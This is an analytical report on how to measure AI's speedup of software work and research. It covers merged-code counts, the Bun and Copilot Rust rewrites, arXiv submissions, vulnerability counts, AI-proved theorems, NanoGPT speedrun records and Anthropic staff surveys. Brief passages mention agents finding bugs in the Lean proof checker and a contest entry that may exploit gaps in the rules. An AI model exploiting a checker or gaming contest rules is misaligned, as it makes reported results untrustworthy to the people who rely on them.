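Studies of AI's effect on developers rarely measure only the speedup on the old mix of tasks or only the speedup on the new mix. Transcripts record what people do now, so the time savings factors in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) are new-task speedups. A trial with tasks fixed in advance comes closer to measuring the speedup on the old mix, but some developers in the second trial told METR (2026) that they now attempted different types of task to suit the agents. A standard list of occupational tasks doesn't solve the problem if its entries are broad, because people may spend as much time as ever on "preparing reports" while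 switching to the kinds of report that AI writes quickly.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the best-known figure of this kind, an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024. Output per engineer had been flat since 2021, so an earlier baseline would give about the same result. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but adds that the company doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding.

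In July 2026, Kwa argued that even this flawed number implies a value uplift above 2 for Anthropic's researchers, from coding agents alone. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues disagree.

He assumes that a line of code does as much, and is worth as much, as it did before 2025, and that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which was roughly the median answer when Kwa asked people. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

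The calculation is simplest when the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1. The best division of time then stays the same however fast coding becomes, so the rise in code output, *M*, equals the coding speedup. With *β* again as the original share of time spent coding, value uplift is

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

At any other elasticity *σ*, researchers move time into or out of coding. If coding is *g* times as fast, the best share of time to spend on it is

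s = β · g^(σ−1) / [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]

Code output rises because coding is faster and because the time spent on it changes, so *M* = *g* · *s*/*β*. The denominator of *s* also appears in Kwa's formula for a researcher's uplift, where it equals *U*^(σ−1). Substituting it gives

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Since *M* is 8, each elasticity implies one coding speedup and one value uplift:

| Elasticity | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Value uplift |
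|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would have moved most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup would explain the same output. The offset is nearly perfect only by coincidence, because the rise in code output is close to a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. If output had only quadrupled, the uplift would range from 2.14 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 1.87 at an elasticity of 2.

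Kwa thinks that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, so he puts the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. Demirer and colleagues estimated a lower elasticity of 0.25 from autocomplete, at which an eightfold rise in code would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. Kwa's elasticity describes a researcher's own mix of work, while theirs describes a chain of production stages, so both could be right. But someone confident that extra code can't replace other work could also reverse Kwa's argument and conclude that Anthropic's researchers are writing a lot of code that isn't worth their time.

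The result depends much more on the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. At an elasticity of 1, the uplift is exactly 2 if that share was a third, and 1.7 if it was a quarter. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share but keeps it at one half throughout.

His second model relaxes the assumption that all code is alike. In it, AI's speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of its speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers originally split their coding time equally between the two, writing eight times as many lines implies that they now write low-stakes code 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then 2.49. It ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 as the original low-stakes share of coding time falls from 90% to 30%.

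### What would break the argument

At an elasticity of 1, the uplift is below 2 only if useful code has grown less than fourfold, which would mean the eightfold figure overstates the growth by more than a factor of two. Kwa considers three ways this could happen.

AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a rough central estimate from METR's first trial, code output has grown 4.4-fold rather than 8-fold, and Kwa's second model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains more than a factor of two. Code per person was already at 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and has since risen to 5.8 and then 8 times, but he doesn't think the newer models are much wordier. He concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.

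Researchers may also write code that is barely worth having, although its value has a lower limit if they choose sensibly. Someone who spends an hour getting an agent to build a tool, instead of writing important code by hand, must think the tool is worth at least as much as that code. If the tool would have taken 25 hours by hand, its code could be worth as little as 1/25 as much as the important code per hour of manual work.

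Kwa's third possibility is that people may not choose their work sensibly. Coding with agents can be fun, and they may do more of it than their research needs.

Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks these problems together could defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, useful code has grown about 2.7-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric. He is also more worried than Kwa about which people the figure covers.

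Rush's last point could matter a great deal, because eightfold is an average. If one contributor in ten writes 71 times as much code as before and the other nine write the same amount as before, average output is still eight times as high. But if everyone originally spent half their time coding, the average uplift is only 1.74. The real distribution is surely less extreme, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. If half the staff write twice as much code as before and the other half write 14 times as much, the average uplift is 2.6.

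Some omitted factors would raise the estimate. If AI also makes researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. An uplift above 2 seems more likely than not, but two moderate errors in the same direction would bring it below 2. Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting how its researchers now divide their time and how much of the merged code they could delete without losing anything they use.

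### Two rewrites that hardly count as releases

A count of releases has the opposite fault to a count of lines, because a vast project may add only one release or none.

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes translating its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He wanted to stop recurring memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler rejects. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults without seeing its reasoning. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this was also an advertisement for Claude.

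Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. That is roughly 1,100 person-days compared with his 11, a task speedup of 100. But he writes that the team would never have done it by hand and would have kept fixing the errors one at a time. The 100 is therefore a new-task speedup. The team evidently valued the port at less than three person-years of work.

The port consisted of 6,778 commits, one pull request and no release, because Sumner merged the code before he was confident enough to publish it as a new version. Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) found that by 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a tagged release, after at least one every month since 2022. A count of releases would have shown no output for those weeks, yet Anthropic had been shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in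 July by searching the copy of Claude Code on his computer, and concluded that Bun in Rust was running on millions of devices.

GitHub more gradually rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the rewrite wasn't affordable before agents. He drove most of the work himself and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports his estimates that the rewrite took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team without agents would have needed a year or two. Teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software, as Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, although GitHub promoted it as the work of one engineer.

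Toub's team replaced one component at a time and published 135 ordinary releases during the rewrite. Most of those would presumably have appeared anyway, so the rewrite may have added nothing to the release count. Pull request counts are no better a measure. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) puts GitHub's total at 128, while Bun's port needed only one pull request for a change of similar size.

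Weighting each change by the hours it would take by hand, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's Codex, would capture both projects. But it would also credit Bun with three engineer-years of output for work the team wouldn't have spent that much time on.

Many programmers would say a low count is about right for a rewrite. Engineer's Codex cites Joel Spolsky's warning in 2000 that rewriting a program from scratch is the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Engineers spend months on the rewrite, and customers end up with the product they already had.

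The new versions of Bun and Copilot did benefit users, but much less than you would expect from the volume of code. For Bun, Sumner lists 128 fixed bugs, a 2–5% speedup, and a large reduction in memory use for some jobs. When Claude Code switched to the new version, it started 10% faster on Linux and, in his words, "barely anyone noticed". In GitHub's own tests, the new Copilot software ran 3 to 21 times as fast as the old. However, the largest gains need a mode that users still had to switch on in October, and anyone who mostly waits for the language model to reply will notice less of a difference.

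The developers may benefit more if the new code is easier to change. The benefit would show up later as faster work on features, and nobody would trace it back to the rewrite.

Rewrites are also unusually easy for agents, because the old program specifies exactly what the new one should do. Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked in either language. A new feature has no such specification, so neither project is a good guide to how much agents speed up the development of new products.

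### Reliability, private tools, discarded work and debt

Output counts mostly leave out improvements in software reliability. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Suppose the errors had affected one request in 100. The number of successful requests would then rise by only about 1%, but a customer sending 100 requests a day would go from one failure a day to one every 1,000 days.

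Tools that people build for themselves usually go uncounted because nobody publishes them. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors started making personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had also reduced the effort, but not enough for him to bother. If an app would have taken ten hours with the earlier tools and now takes half an hour, his choices imply that it is worth more than half an hour of his time and less than ten hours. The apps that people do publish have not increased total app use so far.

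Discarded work can also be valuable. In Engineer's Codex, a developer of a popular agent describes spending a week testing ideas that had never been worth the time and finding several that clearly improved it. If the values of five designs for a feature are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, the best will on average be about 12% better than one chosen at random. A team that builds all five and keeps the best still ships one feature. Decisions are also easier to reverse when rewriting code takes little effort. Programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), remarked that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, so it could drop Rust just as easily.

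The problems are harder to see because many of them appear later. Sumner found 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. About 4% of Bun's new code sits in sections that Rust's compiler can't fully check for memory errors, and his team plans to shrink that share gradually. Lockwood counted 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's automated account at the end of July, up from 1,277 less than three weeks earlier. Not all of them concerned the port, and some may have fixed old problems, but someone or something still has to check them. Lockwood also suspected that the $165,000 left out much of the cost, such as testing and Anthropic staff time. At GitHub, according to Jovanović, no human read all 800,000 lines.

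Activity counts can even include repairs as output. Each repair adds a commit and often a pull request, so a project with more faults to fix will look more productive than an otherwise identical project with fewer.

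## Counting research output: papers, proofs and algorithm records

Researchers are publishing more than they did before AI. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two.

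A doubling in the number of papers is weak evidence that researchers are discovering twice as much. Writing up a result used to take weeks, which discouraged researchers from publishing minor ones. A language model can now draft the text in minutes, so a weak result takes little work to publish and a strong one is easy to split across several papers.

arXiv's volunteer moderators can't keep up. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, and on 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now decides how much science enters the record. If she is right, future counts will partly measure the cap. It hasn't reduced the total yet, though. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, presumably because few authors were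 posting more than two papers a month anyway.

### What happens when authors start using AI

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of AI's effect on individual authors. The researchers studied 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They built a detector by comparing the words in abstracts from before 2023 with the words GPT-3.5 used when it rewrote them. They counted an author as an AI user from the first paper whose abstract looked AI-assisted, and compared each user's output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. They left out the main AI subfields, which were growing fast for other reasons.

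Authors who started using AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mostly social science and law). The increase was larger for people who probably found writing in English harder. It ranged from 43% to 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. AI therefore seems to have saved a lot of writing time, which raises the number of papers more than the number of discoveries.

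Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of causation is uncertain. Their detector can identify a new AI user only when that person posts a paper, so a productive spell makes detection more likely. Prolific authors may also turn to AI because they have so much to write. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found more AI-modified text in papers whose first authors posted often. But the data end in June 2024, and today's models can help with far more than writing.

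Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good prose has stopped being a sign of good research. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and checked whether each paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

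So we can't fix the paper count by giving more weight to polished papers. Counting only published papers has a different problem, because journals and conferences have limited space and reviewers. If they accept the same number of papers every year, that count will stay flat however much research improves.

### Public records of discoveries

In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for measures closer to the discoveries themselves. They gathered every public series they could find on software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms, plotted each one, and checked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effect might become visible. They call their conclusions "very loose observations" and did not base them on a formal statistical test. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and expect some mistakes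 to remain.

Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, show the sharpest acceleration. Each confirmed vulnerability gets an entry in a public catalogue. The last column below extends the 2026 figures to a full year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 yearly rate, relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 |
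| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 |

In curl, the number of new vulnerabilities rated above low severity rose from 2 to 14. Across all the sources, however, serious vulnerabilities increased less than minor ones, and the number that attackers use has grown more slowly still. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities may catch up.

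It is also unclear how much of the rise AI caused. AI is credited with finding 42% of this year's published vulnerabilities in curl, but only 11% in Firefox and about 1% at Microsoft. People may be using AI without saying so, or searching harder because they fear attackers who use AI.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear sign that algorithms are improving faster. They tracked seven series, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of the commercial optimisation program Gurobi, and the time it takes to train a small image classifier. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in that rate. Gurobi's four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 brought speed gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 1%. AI set the latest accepted record for the image classifier by cutting the training time by 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

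They find this puzzling, since researchers have reported many cases of AI improving algorithms. They suggest that people may be spending more on searching for vulnerabilities, that AI may be better suited to that work, that the data on algorithms may be worse, or that AI companies may be keeping their algorithmic improvements secret. The last explanation matters most for the pace of AI progress.

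### Mathematics before and after the autumn of 2026

In August, Cunningham and Rush judged that mathematics had accelerated "somewhat". The number of combinatorics papers had nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but Cunningham and Rush didn't treat papers as discoveries. They preferred to count solutions to open problems that mathematicians had listed in advance, and found that AI had helped solve three of these in 2026.

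The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 problems. People solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. Between his last revision in December 2025 and mid-August, people and AI solved two more and half of another. Even if we count the half as a whole, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in that time about one time in nine, so the faster pace could be luck. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had no AI solutions, and its rate of solutions had slowed since 2010.

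The autumn's results are much harder to attribute to luck. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how an AI-written proof settled another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. According to Anthropic, in an account Cunningham and Rush now quote, the work began when Jarred Sumner, the engineer who ported Bun, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Sumner is not a mathematician. People had solved only one of the seven in the 26 years after the prize began. At that rate, the chance of two more within any given three months is well below one in a thousand.

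On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. That is almost two papers per problem, which shows why papers are a bad unit. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

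The cautious August conclusion is therefore out of date for mathematics, where the acceleration is now obvious. But we can't say that mathematicians discover two or ten times as much as before, because nobody knows how many of those 4,000 problems people would have solved in a normal year. All 372 results also appeared on the same day, which would put a huge spike in any monthly series, although the model may have worked on them for much longer.

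Effort is just as hard to measure. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. If the failed attempts took as long, the total would be about 32 hours for each problem on which the model made progress (4,000 × 3 / 372), which is still very little by human standards.

The Navier–Stokes proof took about 88 hours of work by agents, plus 17 hours to turn it into a form that a computer could check. But OpenAI began the attempt after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had by then worked on the problem for almost a year, with heavy use of AI, and hastily published their own results once they learned of OpenAI's. Even a rumour that a problem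 is solvable saves effort, because people then know where to look. So 88 hours probably underestimates the work behind the discovery.

None of this changes the August reading on algorithms. Evidence of better training methods has to come from records of those methods, even if a model that can prove hard theorems might be expected to find them too.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, closely resembles AI companies' work. Every entry trains a model with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts unseen text to a set accuracy. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

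In April 2026, METR published a classification of all 77 records, made with the help of Claude Code. METR graded each record by depth. A shallow record might come from upgrading a software library, a moderate one needs some expertise, and a deep one rests on a new idea. A breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely, such as the Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that was later used to train two large Chinese models. METR also noted whether each idea was taken unchanged from elsewhere, adapted, or invented for the contest.

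Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times, for a combined speedup of roughly 31 times. Shallow and moderate changes together made training 21 times as fast, and deeper changes contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Most of the progress thus came from work that agents might be expected to do well.

Agents contributed to only 4 of the 77 records (5%), all since late 2025 and each with a human co-contributor. METR rated none of the four as deep or as invented, though one agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. By August agents had contributed to five records, and Cunningham and Rush thought agents accounted for a fairly small share of the overall speedup.

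Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a fifth of recent human records were deep, four picked at random would include no deep ones 41% of the time. METR found that the agents' records looked much like other recent ones. The 5% figure may also be too low, because people can use AI without crediting it. The leaderboard also doesn't show failed attempts by people or agents.

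Later experiments on a related contest suggest that agents are more capable than the 5% implies. The contest counts training steps instead of time and limits entrants mostly to changing the optimiser. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes letting Codex and Claude Code work on the contest for two weeks in spring. Claude got the count down to 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. That 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips.

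The human record has since fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a larger test of 18 models, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 in just under nine days, which is 82% of the way to the human record. Agents can evidently reproduce much of the improvement people have made, though some of the same ideas may have been in their training data. Only beating the record would speed up progress, and none of the models did.

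### When each discovery is harder than the last

A steady series of records can hide a large change in how much work goes into them. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, shows this with computer chips. The number of components on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but only because the industry kept adding researchers. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

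Suppose that contestants set ten records every year, and that a record takes 25% more work each year than it did the year before.

| Year | Work per record without AI (hours) | Records | Total work without AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 125 | 10 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 156 | 10 | 1,563 |
| 4 | 195 | 10 | 1,953 |

The leaderboard looks the same every year. The contestants may have worked 1,953 hours in year 4 with no help from AI. Or they may still have worked 1,000 hours, with AI giving them a labour multiplier of 1.95. Without AI, those 1,000 hours would have produced only about five records. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how many hours people worked.

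In this example, if people work the same hours, AI has to make them more than 25% faster every year for the number of records to rise. If it made them 20% faster each year, the number would fall by 4% a year. A flat series is therefore consistent with a substantial and growing speedup, and Stockfish's steady gain of 50 points a year may be an example. It is equally consistent with more volunteers and no speedup.

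Some of the series Cunningham and Rush collected suggest that progress is getting harder. One is the exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered the best proven value from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but the six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. Either the problem has become much harder or fewer people are working on it, and the record alone doesn't show which.

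The same reasoning applies to a rising series. Anthropic has promised up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If people spend ten times as much and find ten times as many vulnerabilities, they find no more per dollar than before. Vulnerabilities also run out, at least in code that people rarely change. The count for OpenSSL could fall back in a year or two because agents have found most of what was there, which would not mean that AI had become worse.

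### Which counts are hard to inflate

Formally checked proofs offer the best protection against error. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to withdraw the three within a day because of a sign error. None of them came with Lean code, whereas about 45% of the 722 did.

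Someone still has to check that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any attempt to prove it. The more serious risk is a correct proof of something less than the paper's main result. Xena estimates that this applies to about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For one of them, a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a count of checked proofs would still have included it.

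The checker can have bugs too, and AI has become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes two investigations of such bugs in August. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a formal consistency proof. Breitner, who supervised the proof, has not seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Lean can't check whether a theorem was worth proving. An agent could prove a million pointless theorems, so the number of checked proofs is as easy to inflate as the number of papers. This count becomes a good measure when people fix the list of problems beforehand and whoever attempts them also reports the failures. OpenAI's 372 out of 4,000 comes close to this. If the company gave its next model the remaining 3,600 or so problems, the success rate would be informative, though hard to compare with the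 first because the easiest problems would be gone.

Contest records are also hard to inflate, because the rules don't change and anyone can rerun the code. Occasionally an entry wins by exploiting a gap in the rules, and the image classifier contest has not accepted one recent AI-assisted claim that raises this concern. The record time is a better measure than the number of records, because a contestant who finds a 10% improvement can submit it as five records of about 2% each, but the final training time will be the same.

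Counts of confirmed vulnerabilities are easier to inflate. A maintainer has to agree that each flaw is real, which keeps out false reports but not large numbers of minor ones. In curl, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Counting only the more serious flaws and recording what people spent on the search would help.

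## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, so public records can't show whether their own research has sped up. The best evidence, most of it about Anthropic, comes from figures the companies choose to publish and from an assessment METR made inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### What Anthropic publishes

Besides the eightfold rise in merged code, Anthropic has published these measures of Claude's part in its work:

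| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | a few per cent (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Success rate on the most open-ended tasks | about 26% (six months before) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speedup of code that trains a small model | 3x (May 2025) | 52x (April 2026) |
| Suggests a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

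Claude's true share of the code is probably well above 80%. At 80%, engineers who merge eight times as much code as in 2024 would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as they did then, which is hard to believe when one employee reports writing no code for about five months. If they now write half as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share is 94%. But this share doesn't measure speed, because it would be just as high at a company that had handed all its coding to AI and gained nothing.

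Success rates are more informative. A separate copy of Claude grades each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In one open-ended case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. The success rate could also rise because staff have learned which problems to give Claude, or because the grader is lenient. The rate leaves out the time people spend noticing and repairing failures.

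The training-code test is the easiest to compare over time, because Anthropic gives every new model the same task: make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The possible speedup depends heavily on how much time the starting code wastes. Removing all the waste makes code 50 times as fast if it wasted 98% of its running time, but only twice as fast if it wasted half. Anthropic's main training code presumably wastes far less than the test code, so it could not be made 52 times as fast.

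For the last row of the table, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, the model's 64% score doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more interesting, though with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

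Anthropic also had a group of agents run a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents worked 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but the computing cost only about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is much of the difficulty in research. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

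Outsiders have less evidence about OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimates for Codex suggest a growing gain there too, but they cover one public project and none of the company's research.

### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked only about the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the tools and clean-up jobs that people take on because AI makes them easy.

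Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than its staff estimated. If they overestimated their speedup by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial, about 1.5, the real figure was about 2.7. In Redwood Research's commentary on the poll, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's labour multiplier was as high as 4. The poll result and Greenblatt's view could both be right, since people can produce four times as much on a project while their meetings and decisions take as long as before.

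By October the reported gain had tripled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Part of the increase may come from a change in what staff were estimating. In March, they estimated the gain on projects they would have done anyway. In October, they seem to have estimated it for whatever they were then working on, which people choose partly because AI is good at it. A few enthusiasts can also raise an average more easily than a median.

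A survey can also bias answers downward. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. In May, METR argued in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the results were little evidence either way. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand.

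Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and opening lines, that it would use the survey to help rule out a higher risk level. It followed up with the five people who initially gave an answer above the lowest one. One never directly answered the question, and METR pointed out that Anthropic counted this as a no.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of this kind, based on METR's own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating a field during months of public use. But METR objected to asking whether a model could replace a researcher completely, because research could speed up enormously even without that if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

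The poll of 130 people is less open to these criticisms, since it was larger and respondents gave a number. But it still relies on people judging how AI affects their own work, which they do badly. METR recommended tracking measures that don't depend on people's impressions, such as how efficient algorithms are becoming and how much a company spends on research.

### How a capability index works

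If AI speeds up research, models should improve faster. Measuring that improvement requires a scale that gives both old and new models a meaningful score. No single benchmark does this for long, because early models score almost nothing on a hard benchmark and later models get nearly everything right on an easy one.

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, solves this with item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a standard version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

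score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* says how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Here is an invented example with *a* = 1, an easy benchmark of difficulty 0 and a hard one of difficulty 4:

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
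|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The index shows two equal steps of progress. On the easy benchmark alone, progress seems to have slowed, because the score rose by 38 points and then by 10, while on the hard one it seems to have sped up. The index would show the same steps even if the weakest model had been tested only on the easy benchmark and the strongest only on the hard one, as long as the middle model had been tested on both.

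Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of these overlap with Epoch AI's public data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

The method becomes imprecise when models approach a perfect score. In the formula, a rise from 98% to 99% counts about 18 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, so a single faulty question can noticeably change a strong model's score. This matters for Anthropic because its latest models get nearly everything right on more and more of its benchmarks.

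To detect an acceleration, analysts plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen time *T*:

score = S + b₁·(t − T) before *T*

score = S + b₂·(t − T) after *T*

The slope ratio, *b₂*/*b₁*, is how many times faster scores rise after *T* than before. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the later line on METR's graph of the AECI rises by 29 points a year. METR's central ratio of 1.9 then implies that scores rose by about 15 points a year before *T*.

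These trend lines are based on few models. In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted its own earlier trend to just the eight models that had set a new record. The lines also depend on each model's date. METR knew the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

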